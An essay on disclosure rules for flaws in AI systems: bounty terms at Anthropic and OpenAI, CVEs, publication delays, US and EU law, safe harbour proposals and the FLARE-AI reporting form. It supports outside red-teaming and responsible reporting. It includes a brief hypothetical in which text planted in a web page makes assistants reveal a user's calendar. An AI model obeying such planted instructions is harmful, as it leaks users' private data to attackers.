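| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Accepted participants | Only with express consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, security (older rules) | Anyone who meets the rules | After authorisation, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days |
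| OpenAI, biology (GPT-5.5 round) | Accepted participants | The non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |

OpenAI's 90 days are a target, so a researcher is not automatically free to publish on the 91st day, but she can reasonably complain from then on.

OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports a flaw privately first and usually publishes only with the software owner's consent. But it does not commit to a fixed timetable, and it may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the owner cannot be reached or has not acted diligently. It may also publish after a disagreement over the flaw's severity or how to patch it.

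At least the first few of these exceptions are sensible, because an owner who never answers should not be able to keep a flaw secret for ever. OpenAI's inbound rules contain no similar exceptions for a researcher whose report to OpenAI goes unanswered, though the same reasoning seems to apply.

### Which flaws get a public record

A finding can also become public through a CVE, an identifier that anyone can look up. OpenAI issues CVEs for flaws in its own products. It often reserves one as soon as it has confirmed a flaw and started fixing it, and gives the number to the finder. The entry stays hidden until OpenAI discloses the flaw. OpenAI then also lists the CVE on its website and, if asked, credits the finder by name or alias.

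OpenAI issues CVEs only for exploitable, important flaws, generally in software it distributes rather than on its own servers. This makes practical sense, since a CVE helps people work out whether they need to update their software, and ChatGPT's users cannot update its servers. But the public loses a record of what went wrong. Longpre and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* that people using a hosted service often cannot see which version they have, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the company fixes it. Other researchers then cannot easily check a published account.

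OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model safety failures from its CVE policy. Customers therefore cannot use the CVE list to check whether OpenAI has fixed a particular jailbreak, even one reported months ago.

### How long should a flaw stay secret?

OpenAI asks researchers to wait before publishing because secrecy can protect users until the company has fixed the flaw or sufficiently reduced the danger. This is a strong reason for a short delay. If a researcher published a way to read strangers' conversations on the day she found it, anyone could use it until the company changed its code.

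Keeping a flaw confidential protects users less over time because an attacker may discover it independently. If the chance of that were 2% each week, the cumulative chance would be 23% after 13 weeks, or about 90 days, and 65% after a year. Meanwhile, users who do not know about the flaw cannot protect themselves, for instance by switching off the feature.

Some repairs take longer than 90 days. Microsoft needed about four months to fix EchoLeak. This justifies letting a company ask for more time and explain why it needs it, but not leaving the publication date open from the start.

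Publication, or the prospect of it, also gives a company a reason to fix flaws quickly. Longpre and colleagues cite research on software which found that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches. That evidence may not apply to jailbreaks, which often have no ready fix, so a jailbreak could keep working after it is published.

Other researchers learn from published flaws too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers who are unsure what they may publish sometimes share their findings only with close contacts. This makes the work harder to reproduce and delays the public release of the most sensitive findings. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

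The case for keeping a flaw secret even after it has been fixed is strongest for jailbreaks, because a technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model or, with a few changes, on Claude itself. If a jailbreak helps people get instructions for a biological weapon, publishing its exact text is a bad idea no matter how long the finder has waited.

But Anthropic's agreement covers much more than the exact prompts and answers. Participants need permission even to say that a certain type of attack got past an old filter, although Anthropic has published the same kind of information about its classifiers. A narrower agreement could keep the prompts and answers secret but let participants describe the type of attack and its result once the flaw is fixed. Some descriptions would still reveal too much, so Anthropic might want to read them first, preferably with a deadline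 for objecting.

The case for a deadline seems much clearer for ordinary security flaws, because attackers usually have little left to exploit once the company has repaired its servers. A flaw in software that people install, or in a component that other companies use, may justify a longer wait.

### What US law leaves open

A researcher who tests a system without its owner's permission may break the law, even if she means well. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are also crimes.

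Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues think AI developers could use the CFAA against people who make a model do something its developer did not intend, though they admit the legal analysis is complicated. They cite one related accusation. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. JD Supra notes that searching for flaws in order to extort a computer's owner does not qualify.

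The policy gives researchers only limited protection. According to Mondaq, it doesn't affect civil claims under the CFAA, so a company can still sue. It is also only guidance, which a later administration can change. The department has archived its announcement of the policy with a warning that it may be out of date. That doesn't mean the policy has been withdrawn, and CyberScoop still described it in 2026 as a foundation for new protections. But a researcher relying on it would be wise to check the current instructions to prosecutors.

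The definition also fits AI research imperfectly. Looking for a way to read other people's chats is clearly security testing, but someone who investigates whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women might find no security flaw.

Copyright law leaves a similar gap. The US Copyright Office grants limited exemptions from Section 1201 for security research. By the time of the 2024 paper, a petition had asked for an exemption covering research into bias in generative AI. In January 2026, HackerOne still cited recommendations to exempt AI research, which suggests researchers did not yet have the broad exemption they wanted.

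### What safe harbour covers

A company can remove some of this risk by authorising the research, since it is hard to accuse someone of unauthorised access when the owner has given permission. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if a researcher follows its bounty rules, but reserves the final decision for itself. If it changes the rules, earlier reports are still covered by the version in force when it received them.

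Anthropic's final say over whether a researcher is protected matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a researcher testing with her own two accounts accidentally opens a stranger's conversation. She stops, keeps no copy and mentions it in her report, as the rules require. If Anthropic believes her, it has promised not to sue. If it suspects she was looking around on purpose, it decides whether she deserves protection, even though it is also the company that might sue her.

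In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues objected to companies deciding for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic were then using nearly identical wording to reserve that decision. Such wording can discourage people even if neither company has abused its power, because a graduate student cannot easily afford to find out in court how a company will interpret "good faith".

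Safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. Anthropic can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or give permission to test a supplier's software. The Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI staff accounts partly through an outside company's forum software, and a promise from OpenAI would not have bound that company. The same problem can arise when a researcher tests an agent that connects to other firms' tools.

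GitHub reduces this risk by controlling what it passes on. It may give another affected company the substance of a report, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name or contact details only with her written permission. These limits help if GitHub is the company's only source of information, but not if the company has already spotted her in its own logs.

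Legal protection is less clear for people looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic's security bounty rules do not explicitly extend safe harbour to jailbreak research. OpenAI's older rules include it for research on model safety issues. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI added this protection after reading an early draft of their paper.

### Proposals for a broader promise

The 2024 paper calls for two commitments from AI companies. The first is a legal safe harbour for all good-faith research into a system's flaws, including jailbreaks and other output that the usage policy normally forbids. The company would waive its claims under the CFAA and DMCA, and any terms of service that prohibit the research. If someone else took legal action against the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Someone outside the company would need a say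 in what counts as good faith.

The second is a technical safe harbour against account suspensions, which can end a project without any lawsuit. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

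One objection to a legal safe harbour is that anyone caught extracting dangerous material could claim to be a researcher. According to the paper, protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who broke the disclosure rules, harmed users or committed a crime would have none. This works well for most flaws but is less reassuring for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because a court cannot take the knowledge back.

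The paper suggests two ways to tell researchers from attackers when managing accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through keys that the company can trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access, run a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

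Advance approval would suit dangerous biology better, because someone vets the researcher before the experiment. But it would bring back some problems of private programmes. A company could choose only friendly partners, as the paper acknowledges, and an independent researcher without a university might find no one to vouch for her.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

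On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. It covers tests of how a model behaves, including attempts to get round its safety measures. An older text, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, covers ordinary security research and is switched on by default for new programmes. Companies must opt in to the AI version and can then remove it only through HackerOne's staff. Neither changes the scope of a bounty, so a researcher might have legal protection for finding a jailbreak but receive no payment for it.

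According to HackerOne, a good safe harbour should protect good-faith research even if it took place before the researcher accepted any terms, and the company should not be able to withdraw that protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree about what good faith means, they should look to common best practices rather than let the company decide alone. This is fairer, but it still provides no independent judge.

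The standard can conflict with a company's own rules. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's old VDP marks the programme as protected by the Gold Standard, but under Anthropic's rules on the same page, Anthropic alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher could not tell from the page which would prevail. In the record of the public bounty's first rules, the entries for both safe harbours are blank, perhaps only because nobody had filled them in.

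### One flaw, three developers

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al., ICML 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Three let people report anonymously, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Disclosure can still be slow where a route exists. The nine included Anthropic's form, although Anthropic required written notice before anyone could publish.

The same form was one of the three that allowed anonymity, but it belonged to Anthropic's old VDP. HackerOne checks identity, so a researcher who wants to be paid probably has to tell the platform who she is, even if Anthropic keeps her name private.

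These differences are especially inconvenient when one flaw affects several companies. Suppose a researcher discovers that text planted in a web page makes assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reveal a user's calendar. To report it to all three, she would have to complete three security forms, each with its own definitions and rules. In the survey, Anthropic's form had five required fields, Google's had eight or nine and OpenAI's had four, for a total of 17 or 18. If she reported the flaw to only one company, the others might never hear about it, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

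FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with a single form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. In this example, the researcher would answer no, yes and no, and the form would treat the flaw as a vulnerability.

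She then selects the three companies' assistants and describes what happened. Based on her answers, the form lists suggested recipients. Besides the developers, these might include a public database and the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps several companies respond to the same flaw. She chooses who receives the report, and FLARE-AI sends it by email or directly into their systems in a machine-readable format. She can also download it and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default.

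A researcher who finds a flaw involving planted instructions should probably not report it to the public database until the companies have fixed it. The reporting system can send the full technical details to developers and only the public information to databases, but even a brief description might help an attacker who already knows how planted instructions work.

Companies that receive reports of the same flaw at the same time may still finish their repairs at different times. If three companies need 10, 40 and 120 days, publishing after the first repair exposes users of the other two assistants. Waiting for all three leaves the first company's customers unaware of the flaw for another 110 days. Even if each company has an 80% chance of finishing within 90 days, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51%, assuming their delays are unrelated.

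FLARE-AI lets the researcher state when she intends to publish, but it can't make three companies accept the same date. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center could negotiate a shared date, so that the slowest company doesn't effectively decide for everyone.

Confidentiality terms can stop a researcher from warning other companies. Anthropic's public security rules leave researchers free to report similar flaws elsewhere, and the company asked them to do so in its old VDP. But participants in its jailbreak bounty may not take a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for Claude through the bounty and suspects that it works on ChatGPT would need Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI.

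An exception for confidential reports to other affected developers would be worthwhile. Anthropic might object that a competitor would learn how to defeat its filters and that every extra copy of a report could leak. Those risks seem smaller than the risk of leaving another widely used model open to the same dangerous technique.

FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers. It adopts that paper's broad definition of a flaw and its diagnosis that AI reporting is neither streamlined nor compatible across organisations. FLARE-AI turns these ideas into software, which Longpre and colleagues refined with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations committed to connecting their systems to the software.

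During the consultations, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. A single form could make it easier to flood several companies with the same false report, so companies would still need good triage.

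### Material that is illegal to possess

A researcher normally keeps evidence of a flaw and attaches it to her report. With child sexual abuse material, doing so may be a crime, even if a model generated the images. These can be strict-liability offences, for which wanting to report the material is no defence. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material in its form.

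FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves child sexual abuse material. If so, the form blocks the normal report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Child safety experts recommended sending evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, following that body's instructions. Some suggested a separate report for the developer that would identify the model and the type of problem, without any images, prompts or detailed descriptions.

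A company can give up only its own legal claims, so its safe harbour would not protect testers from criminal charges. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for testing whether models produce illegal content and, where appropriate, provide a safe harbour of their own. Protection from criminal charges might have to be written into law to be dependable.

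### What EU law requires

Two of the three EU laws on reporting that Longpre and colleagues mention require organisations to set up coordinated disclosure. The NIS 2 Directive applies to operators of critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to software manufacturers. The Cyber Resilience Act could therefore oblige an AI company to handle reports about ordinary security flaws in software it sells, but it takes effect in stages, so some of its duties may not apply yet.

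Article 73 of the AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This presumably delays most reporting under Article 73 too.

Even when a duty to report incidents applies, it will not cover many of the flaws that bounties uncover, because a jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has misused it may have caused no incident. As Longpre and colleagues describe the three laws, none plainly requires a developer to accept a stranger's report of a jailbreak or to warn other developers about it.

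FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. A developer that learns of an incident through FLARE-AI still has to file its own report where the law requires one.
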